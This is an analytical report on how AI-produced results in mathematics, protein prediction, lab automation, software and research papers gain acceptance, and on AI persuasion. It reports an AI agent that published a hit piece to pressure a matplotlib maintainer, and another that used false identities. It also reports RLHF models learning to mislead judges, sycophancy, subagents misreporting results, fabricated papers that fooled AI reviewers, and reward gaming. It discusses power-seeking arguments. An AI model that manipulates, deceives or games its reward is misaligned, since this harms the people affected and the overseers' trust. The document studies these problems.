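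Five outside physicists did this job for another Millennium problem. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. This is the first half of the prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They said of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it, and relied on Lean to check that the result was correct.

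A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but the expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. Anyone told only that the Lean version had passed would have believed the false proof.

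Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses a different argument that needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check is no evidence for the written proof, but they do not say the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch need not matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the fluid can blow up, but one who wants to reuse the lemma has to check it.

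The same paper argues that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. This rules out a perfect general translator, but people can still compare one paper with one file. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, it found the one in the lemma.

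### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three came from a group that had no Lean proofs. This is what we would expect if Lean catches such errors, though three papers are a small sample.

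Specialists have to read the other 58 per cent in the old way. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and tried to read the solution, but could not follow it. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

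Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. Those proofs were correct, so a formal check would have passed them.

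Many mathematicians resented the release. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement from a group that asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. These objections don't make the proofs less correct, but they could leave OpenAI with correct theorems that few people want to read. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major results that AI systems produce. It also consulted an independent group of mathematicians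 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish.

Some theorems need less help because people are already waiting for them. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says other work has already followed from it, though the company is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

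Many more published theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted what he believed was a proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude and released as 17 million lines of Lean. If the proof is right, every theorem that assumed the hypothesis becomes unconditional at once, even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis holds.

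Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct but had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times reports. For most of history, mathematicians who wanted others to accept a proof had to make them understand it, but Lean removes that need.

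### Where acceptance stands

By late November 2026 mathematicians had largely accepted that the formal proofs are sound, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had awarded no prize for them. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. The institute therefore could not award a prize for any of these results before late 2028.

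OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and blows up under an outside force, which Clay's statement of the problem allows. On 11 September Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The version without an outside force was still open. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper that claims to solve it, but they had not yet released a file of numbers that one step depends on, so nobody else could check the whole argument.

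The day after Alpöge's post about the Riemann proof, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports Lean's mathematics library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. A second article in the same newspaper reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed the statement. The certificate is the better evidence, since the first article names the two organisations and quotes them.

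A formal check of a proof does not establish who deserves credit for it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the September result a milestone, but said it followed a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem for almost a year and had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from their drafts, and OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had ruled this out. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but would not invite Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. Settling this dispute requires access to OpenAI's records, which a correct proof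 does not provide.

### A contest that began before the machine

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. A laboratory can spend months or years measuring one shape. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and his colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years to test whether a computer could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

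The organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose shapes they have just measured, or soon will, but have not published. Competitors receive only the sequences and must submit their predictions before the measured shapes are made public. The usual score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If those percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results.

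CASP is a trial of strength, and a much fairer one than those in Latour's book. The dissenter who visited the Professor read the labels on the vials, but CASP's competitors could not see the answers. The assessors saw group numbers instead of names, so a famous laboratory could not benefit from its name as the finance paper did from Vernon Smith's.

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, entered its program AlphaFold in 2018 and came first in the hardest category. The second version had a median score of 92.4 in 2020, far ahead of everyone else. *Science* reported that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind was cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, tested AlphaFold on a protein from a single-celled microbe. Nobody knew the protein's shape, so nobody could have leaked it. His laboratory had tried for ten years to work it out but could not interpret its X-ray data. With AlphaFold's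 prediction as a guide, his team made sense of the data in half an hour.

DeepMind did not have to persuade the assessors, but the trial depended on many people. Moult and his colleagues had run the contest for 25 years, and experimenters had agreed to hold back their results. AlphaFold had also learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. These people had been recruiting one another since before DeepMind existed. The organizers had built the contest to find out which method worked, whoever had made it, so DeepMind could rely on it.

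The measured shapes were not always a perfect standard. After AlphaFold did badly on one protein in 2020, Huang and colleagues (2021) used its prediction to guide a new analysis of the original nuclear magnetic resonance data. A prediction can therefore expose a weakness in the evidence used to test it, but here specialists were needed to notice the weakness.

Biologists wanted the program at once, and access was the main obstacle. DeepMind did not publish the code until July 2021. By then David Baker's laboratory in Seattle had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from what DeepMind had said in public, and it published RoseTTAFold the same day DeepMind published its code. By July 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offered free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, hundreds of scientists signed a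 letter of protest to press for its release, and the company released the code to academics that November.

The credit went to people. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared one half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

### Robots in the laboratory

In November 2023 a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley reported on the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic powders. A database of calculations supplied 58 compounds predicted to be stable, and programs trained on published papers suggested recipes. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then measured each product with X-rays, which scatter off the layers of atoms in a crystal to produce a pattern of peaks. Another program compared this pattern with the expected one, and if a recipe had mostly failed, the system chose a new one. After 17 days the group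 claimed 41 new materials.

Josh Leeman and Leslie Schoop at Princeton, Robert Palgrave at University College London and several colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded, in a critique published in 2024, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the computer's fits to the X-ray patterns were poor. A more interesting mistake was that the calculations gave each element its own position in the crystal, whereas in real materials two elements often share positions at random. Many of these disordered versions were already known. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a program that looks for the ordered one can easily mistake the disordered one for it.

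Ceder replied that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The A-Lab clearly could make powders without help, but it could not reliably identify them. Its check failed because it shared an assumption with the prediction it was testing. At CASP, the answer came from somebody else's measurement, whereas the A-Lab had no such independent check until its critics volunteered. Those critics did more to establish what the laboratory had made than any supporter.

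Since then, laboratories have had an easier time when they measured how well something performed than when they claimed it was new. In 2025 a group at MIT led by Ju Li reported on CRESt, a system in which AI models chose recipes for robots to make and test. The group used it to look for a better fuel cell catalyst, the component whose failure had ended Électricité de France's plan for an electric car. CRESt explored more than 900 mixtures and ran about 3,500 tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. A fuel cell's power can be measured directly, so the claim did not depend on a program's interpretation of a pattern. But people still did most of the work of finding out why experiments failed, and Li called the system an assistant to researchers.

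In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar project on making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent. Staff still handled the reagents and improved the procedures. The two firms published the result themselves, and it covers one protein, which scientists often use for tests because its glow is easy to measure. Another laboratory would have to repeat the work with a protein that somebody needs.

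### Who discovered the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The two accounts do not contradict each other, since "helped" can mean anything from suggesting the decisive idea to tidying up an analysis. The disagreement also doesn't cast doubt on the enzymes, because what they do doesn't depend on who noticed it. But the group had good reason to object if readers thought Claude had started from nothing. Even without intending to, a company can make its collaborators look like mere helpers, as Pasteur did with his allies, because "AI discovers enzymes" is a better headline than "AI helps a group that has been working on enzymes for four years".

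Buckmaster's complaint about Codex has the same source. Scientists who collaborate with an AI system give it unpublished work, and the company that runs it may also want to announce discoveries. If scientists think they will lose the credit, they may share less. An AI system that depends on specialists' unpublished findings would then have fewer to work with, so an argument over credit could affect which results the system can get right.

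### Code that nobody downloads

Programmers check software with tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. A computer can run thousands of them without human judgement, but somebody has to decide what the right answer is, and code that passes is not always good enough. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of gaps in documentation, testing and style. Newer models are far better programmers, but the people who will have to maintain the code can still reject it for reasons that no test covers.

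According to an MIT Sloan summary, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the upper figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

These numbers do not show where the extra work went. Some of it may have produced bad code that programmers threw away, and some may have improved programs in ways that do not need a separate release. But deciding what to build, reviewing it and agreeing to publish it all take people's time, which did not grow as fast as the code. The flat downloads are easier to explain, because a user who already has a program that does the job has little reason to look for another, however well the new one works. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since automated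 systems download software too, but they are a closer measure than lines of code.

Producing more code can even use up the attention needed to review it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. A false report takes a minute to generate and much longer to refute, so people who had found a real flaw had a harder time getting their reports considered.

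### How much human support each one needed

Mathematics needed the least human support to establish that a result works. Five physicists could vouch for the Yang–Mills statement in about two weeks without following the proof, and they had to be competent but didn't have to be sympathetic. Only results with a Lean version can be checked this way. Each of the others needs at least one patient expert, and the experts are already short of time.

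Protein prediction comes second. Setting up the trial took far more people than reading a Lean statement does, but one trial covers a great many results. AlphaFold also gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, which comparisons with experiment show is a good guide to accuracy, so a biologist can often tell which parts to trust. Software comes third, because every program has its own purpose and someone who understands it has to say what counts as a right answer. Laboratory work needed the most support. People had to supply and repair the A-Lab's successors, and only chemists who disagreed with Ceder's group could establish what the A-Lab itself had made.

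Protein prediction moves to first place when the four are ranked by uptake. Biologists wanted structures before AlphaFold could provide them, and looking one up took almost no effort. Mathematics comes second, but only on average. Thousands of people are waiting to use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while most of the 722 manuscripts still need readers in a profession where some are angry about receiving them. Software is third, and it is the only one of the four where the gap between producing more and people using more has been measured directly.

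Laboratory work probably comes last again. This judgment is based on older cases such as continuous casting, because it is too early to see who will use CRESt's catalyst. Someone would have to manufacture it in quantity, and a carmaker or power company would have to design a product around it.

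## How well AI systems persuade people, and when they have tried

Finding a manufacturer for CRESt's catalyst is the kind of work the boss did in Latour's California laboratory, while his collaborator did the tests. AI systems can already do some of the collaborator's job. They also have one of the boss's skills, since they persuade strangers more effectively than champion debaters do in short written conversations.

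### Debaters and canvassers

The best evidence comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The partner was either a person or an AI model, such as a version of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and nobody told the participant which. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated.

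The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

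Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by bringing back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been chance. Normally the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI's messages to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

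The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. The 13 groups differed in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, but it fits what happened when the AI was slowed down.

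In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants got a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

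### Would it work on specialists?

Nobody has run this experiment on specialists deciding a technical question in their own field. The closest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. This evidence is weak, because a member of the public who knows a lot about a policy is still far from being an expert on it.

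The AI's apparent advantage may be less useful with specialists. A participant in a 14-minute chat cannot check 37 claims. A chemist considering a new catalyst can ask for a sample and test it, and each extra claim gives her another chance to find a mistake. When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, mathematicians had more text than they could use, which made some of them less willing to read.

But specialists do not always check claims. The neurologists who cited weak evidence about beta amyloid for a decade had the training to see what was wrong with it. An AI system that can produce any number of plausible claims might be good at persuading experts in areas where they take one another's word.

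There are two other reasons to expect a smaller advantage in science. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, whereas a scientist often asks for help from people who have known her for years. The stakes were also tiny. A ministry that funds a laboratory has to keep paying for it, so an argument whose effect has mostly worn off within ten months would be of limited use, unless the AI could keep the conversation going. The fading would matter less in peer review, where an author needs reviewers to agree with her only once.

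### Papers under review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three manuscripts written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

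Nobody edited the manuscripts, but the team picked three ideas from about forty that the system had proposed, had it carry out each idea several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. The later account in *Nature*, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. At that rate, three average submissions would bring about two acceptances, so one acceptance is not impressive for a set that people had selected. According to The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions*, *Nature*'s reviewers got the team to tone down its claims about automating the whole research process, because people had helped to filter the results.

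The accepted paper reported that a method for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts had not helped, and the workshop had asked for disappointing results like this. But when Yamada and colleagues read the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between training and testing, so the apparent test on new examples was partly a test of memory. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap. Reviewers miss such mistakes in papers written by humans too, as the surgery journal's trial with planted errors showed.

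AI reviewers may be easier to fool. For *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had run. It used tricks such as claiming enormous improvements, comparing the method only with weak rivals, and hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. The researchers set the pass mark so that the models would accept about 32 per cent of real ICLR submissions, as the conference had. Fake papers that claimed enormous improvements passed 67 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent under a slightly lower mark. Those that compared the method only with weak rivals passed just 32 per cent of the time under the stricter mark.

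The reviewing models sometimes flagged the problem and gave a high score anyway. The model that raised concerns most often, o3, questioned the integrity of 38 per cent of the papers with enormous improvements, and gave a third of those papers a score good enough for acceptance. The researchers then mixed 50 fake papers with 50 real ones and told the reviewers to look for fabrication. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best of the three models correctly told fake papers from real ones 67 per cent of the time, and the other two did no better than chance.

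All these models date from 2025 or earlier. No human reviewed the papers, so the acceptance rates don't show how human experts would judge them. The rates matter if journals and conferences come to rely on AI models for a first screening, because a dishonest author would then have to get past only the model. GPT-5 fabricated results because the researchers told it to, so the experiment shows what a dishonest person could get from such a system, but not whether a system would cheat on its own.

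Agents that had no instruction to deceive behaved very differently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data has changed. It gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing, and told the agent to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

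They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and wrote papers about why the ideas did not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying only a few. More persuasive writing could not have convinced him, because he had spent months on the same question.

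The agents had a reason to exaggerate, since their task was to produce a paper that reviewers would accept, and 7 of 11 collaborators the team surveyed beforehand expected them to cherry-pick results. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents did so. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the data contradicted them. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added qualifications instead of running better experiments, and David Africa, another of the original authors, called the result "dense and heavily hedged". Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five.

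The reviewers may have judged the agents unfairly. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's core members also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, both reviewers were confident, and the team saw much the same failures when it gave one of the questions to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

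The workshop reviewers accepted a paper with a flaw in its code, while the original authors rejected two papers that contained no faked data. The two tests used different systems and standards, so we can't tell exactly why the outcomes differed. One likely reason is that reviewers who have worked on the same question know which experiments are missing, and good presentation can't replace those experiments.

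### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the model is rewarded for the kinds they prefer. This makes a model more helpful, but it also rewards answers that merely look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a text, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 points on the programs.

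The researchers also ran the training with a different reward, which the model received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly, or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and people often marked them as "unsure". Training on approval had instead raised approval while doing little for accuracy. A developer who wants answers that are both correct and accepted has to reward both qualities.

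This experiment used small models and hurried judges, but later evidence is consistent with its result. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a study published in *Science* the same year, Hackenburg and other colleagues trained models to persuade people about politics, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The 2026 experiments help explain this, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones did.

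It is harder to say how much today's best models have this tendency. Developers now also reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as programs that pass tests, which resembles the second kind of training in Wen's experiment. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly had the opposite fault, reporting their results honestly in papers that were hard to read.

### The agent and the maintainer

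In February 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a person who had rejected its work. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to Willison, an account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a small change that might make it run slightly faster. The code was clearly written by an AI system, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

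The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent looked into Shambaugh's background before publishing a post about him. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and that nothing was wrong with the code. Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the change.

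The agent may have been right about the code. But its change answered a request that the project had labelled a "good first issue", a label for easy jobs that suit newcomers. Shambaugh was deciding who should do the job, so showing that the code worked could not settle the matter. The agent needed his consent for its change to be accepted, and when he refused, it attacked him.

It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Its owner later came forward anonymously and described a setup that ran on a schedule with very little supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises a later post by Shambaugh. The owner denied telling the agent to write its post, but its standing instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. So the owner supplied the goal and the combative manner, and the agent apparently chose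 the method. Nobody outside can confirm the owner's story. 404 Media advises caution about such agents in general, because a social network meant for AI agents turned out to contain a lot of human activity.

The attack failed to get the code into matplotlib, but it took up Shambaugh's time. He had more trouble when a reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story and published invented quotes. The site withdrew the article. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which an agent used false identities to pressure a maintainer.

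### Agents that raised money

Agents have also tried to recruit people openly, when told to. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several agents each have a computer and share a chat room while the public watches. In 2025, AI Digest's staff asked four agents to choose a charity and raise money for it. The agents chose Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium, and raised $1,984 in 38 days. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's site, the money came from Twitter campaigns and direct appeals, while the agents struggled with email forms and preferred writing planning documents to asking for donations.

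Later in 2025 the staff asked the agents to design and run an experiment on human volunteers. The agents recruited a few dozen people, but their survey did not include the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare.

In April 2026 the staff set the fundraising task again with much more capable agents. This time the agents raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). They made 29 campaign pages, two games, a YouTube channel and a collaborative poem. They were open about being AI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began an appeal on a forum for people interested in effective giving by saying that the appeal came from an AI agent.

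The comparison between the two years is not a fair measure of ability. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Shoshannah Tekofsky explains that most of the 2025 donations came from people following the project, who could talk to the agents in the chat room and help them when they got stuck. In 2026 the chat room was closed to the public, and fundraising by AI agents was no longer much of a novelty. A strict staff rule also limited the agents' unsolicited messages to people, according to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a progress report by one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026).

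Claude Opus 4.6 did so well at raising money for Save the Children in the same year partly because the researchers found its audience, paying people to take part in a conversation and giving them a pound to donate. The agents in the AI Village had to find their own donors, and most of the people who might have given never saw the 29 pages.

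## Must an AI that pursues technical results become a recruiter?

The agents in the AI Village looked for donors because the staff of AI Digest had told them to raise money. An AI system might also start recruiting people without any such instruction, simply because somebody had asked it for a scientific or engineering result. The case for expecting this builds on Latour's account of science and has four steps:

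1. Technical success requires allies.
2. Some of those allies must be people.
3. A system that optimises for a goal seeks whatever the goal requires.
4. A capable AI system that pursues technical success will therefore become skilled at recruiting people.

Latour and Callon did not draw this conclusion themselves, since the scientists and engineers they followed were all human.

### What the argument assumes

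If success means that a result is correct, few of the allies it needs have to be people. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, and the fishermen's delegates had no influence on the scallop larvae. People who supply the computer or the boat, or who check a formal statement, do not have to be persuaded of the result. If success means uptake, however, some allies must be people by definition.

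The argument sounds convincing partly because "success" changes meaning partway through. In the claim that an AI system pursues technical success, the word brings to mind systems that developers train to prove theorems or pass software tests, where success means that the result works. In the claim that success requires people, it brings to mind Diesel's licensees or the ministries that Électricité de France was counting on, where success means adoption. If "success" means working in both claims, the argument fails, because many correct results need nobody's support. If it means adoption in both, the argument applies only to systems whose goal is adoption, and developers decide whether to build those.

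The claim that an optimiser seeks whatever its goal requires resembles an argument in AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both would help it reach the goal. Human supporters would be useful for many goals too, so the agent would also have a reason to recruit them.

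But an agent must be able to act on such a reason. Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. A chess program prefers winning to losing and needs electricity to win, but it can't bargain with the power company because it can only make chess moves. Likewise, a system that can only submit proofs to Lean can't write to a ministry.

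People also supply much of what a result requires without being recruited, as biologists did for AlphaFold. When someone does have to be persuaded, a colleague can do it, as the head of the California laboratory Latour described did on his collaborator's behalf.

Even a system that seeks support may get very little, as the AI Village agents did in 2026. A system becomes skilled at recruiting if training rewards recruiting or if it learns the skill in some other way. Today's models have already learned a good deal of it from human text and people's ratings, and they out-argue champion debaters. They would be persuasive even if no one had ever asked them for a scientific result, so their skill is not evidence that pursuing technical results turns an AI into a recruiter.

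A weaker claim about incentives still holds. If a system's reward depends on people's decisions, and the system can influence those decisions, training will favour whatever influences them, which could be better results, clearer explanations, flattery or lies. The system need not become a recruiter, because its developer could change the reward or remove the means of influence. If the developer does neither, we should expect some recruiting.

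### One battery, four goals

This example shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose a battery company uses an AI system to design an additive that makes batteries last longer. The additive has a 0.9 chance of working, and if it works, there is a 0.2 chance that a carmaker will adopt it. The company's chance of getting a working additive into cars is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18.

If the company makes the additive five percentage points more likely to work, its chance of success rises from 0.18 to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If it makes uptake five points more likely instead, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, a gain four and a half times as large. The gain from improving either factor is proportional to the other, so an extra point adds more to the weaker one. If the two chances were reversed, the company should work on the additive instead. Électricité de France was in roughly that position when its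 cheap catalysts failed.

These are the company's incentives, and the system has them only if the company passes them on.

Suppose first that the company rewards the system for **correct answers**. The system predicts whether the additive will work, and a laboratory checks. More reliable predictions bring a larger reward, and a carmaker's enthusiasm doesn't affect it, so the company's staff would have to do any recruiting. The system might give better answers if specialists shared unpublished findings with it, as the Copenhagen group did with Claude, but the company can get those findings by offering money or credit.

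The goal of predicting accurately is safe from recruiting only if the prediction cannot change what it describes. A prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues point out that several different predictions might each come true if the system announced them, so the system could choose among them. They also warn that a system that maximised its accuracy over the long term could gain by making the world more predictable. A developer can reduce both risks by grading each answer separately, on questions whose answers no prediction can affect, such as the number of strands in DNA.

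The company could instead reward **measured performance**, such as how many times a battery recharges on a test rig before it wears out. Recruiting does not change the reading on the rig. The system could still benefit from persuading technicians to give it more test time, but fixing the amount of test time would prevent that. The greater danger is that the system will improve the number without improving the battery. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a story, probably untrue, about a factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When its managers changed the quota to weight, it made a few enormous ones. Similarly, the company's system might choose an additive that helps only at the temperature of the test rig. An engineer who tests batteries in real cars can catch this, whether or not she supports the system.

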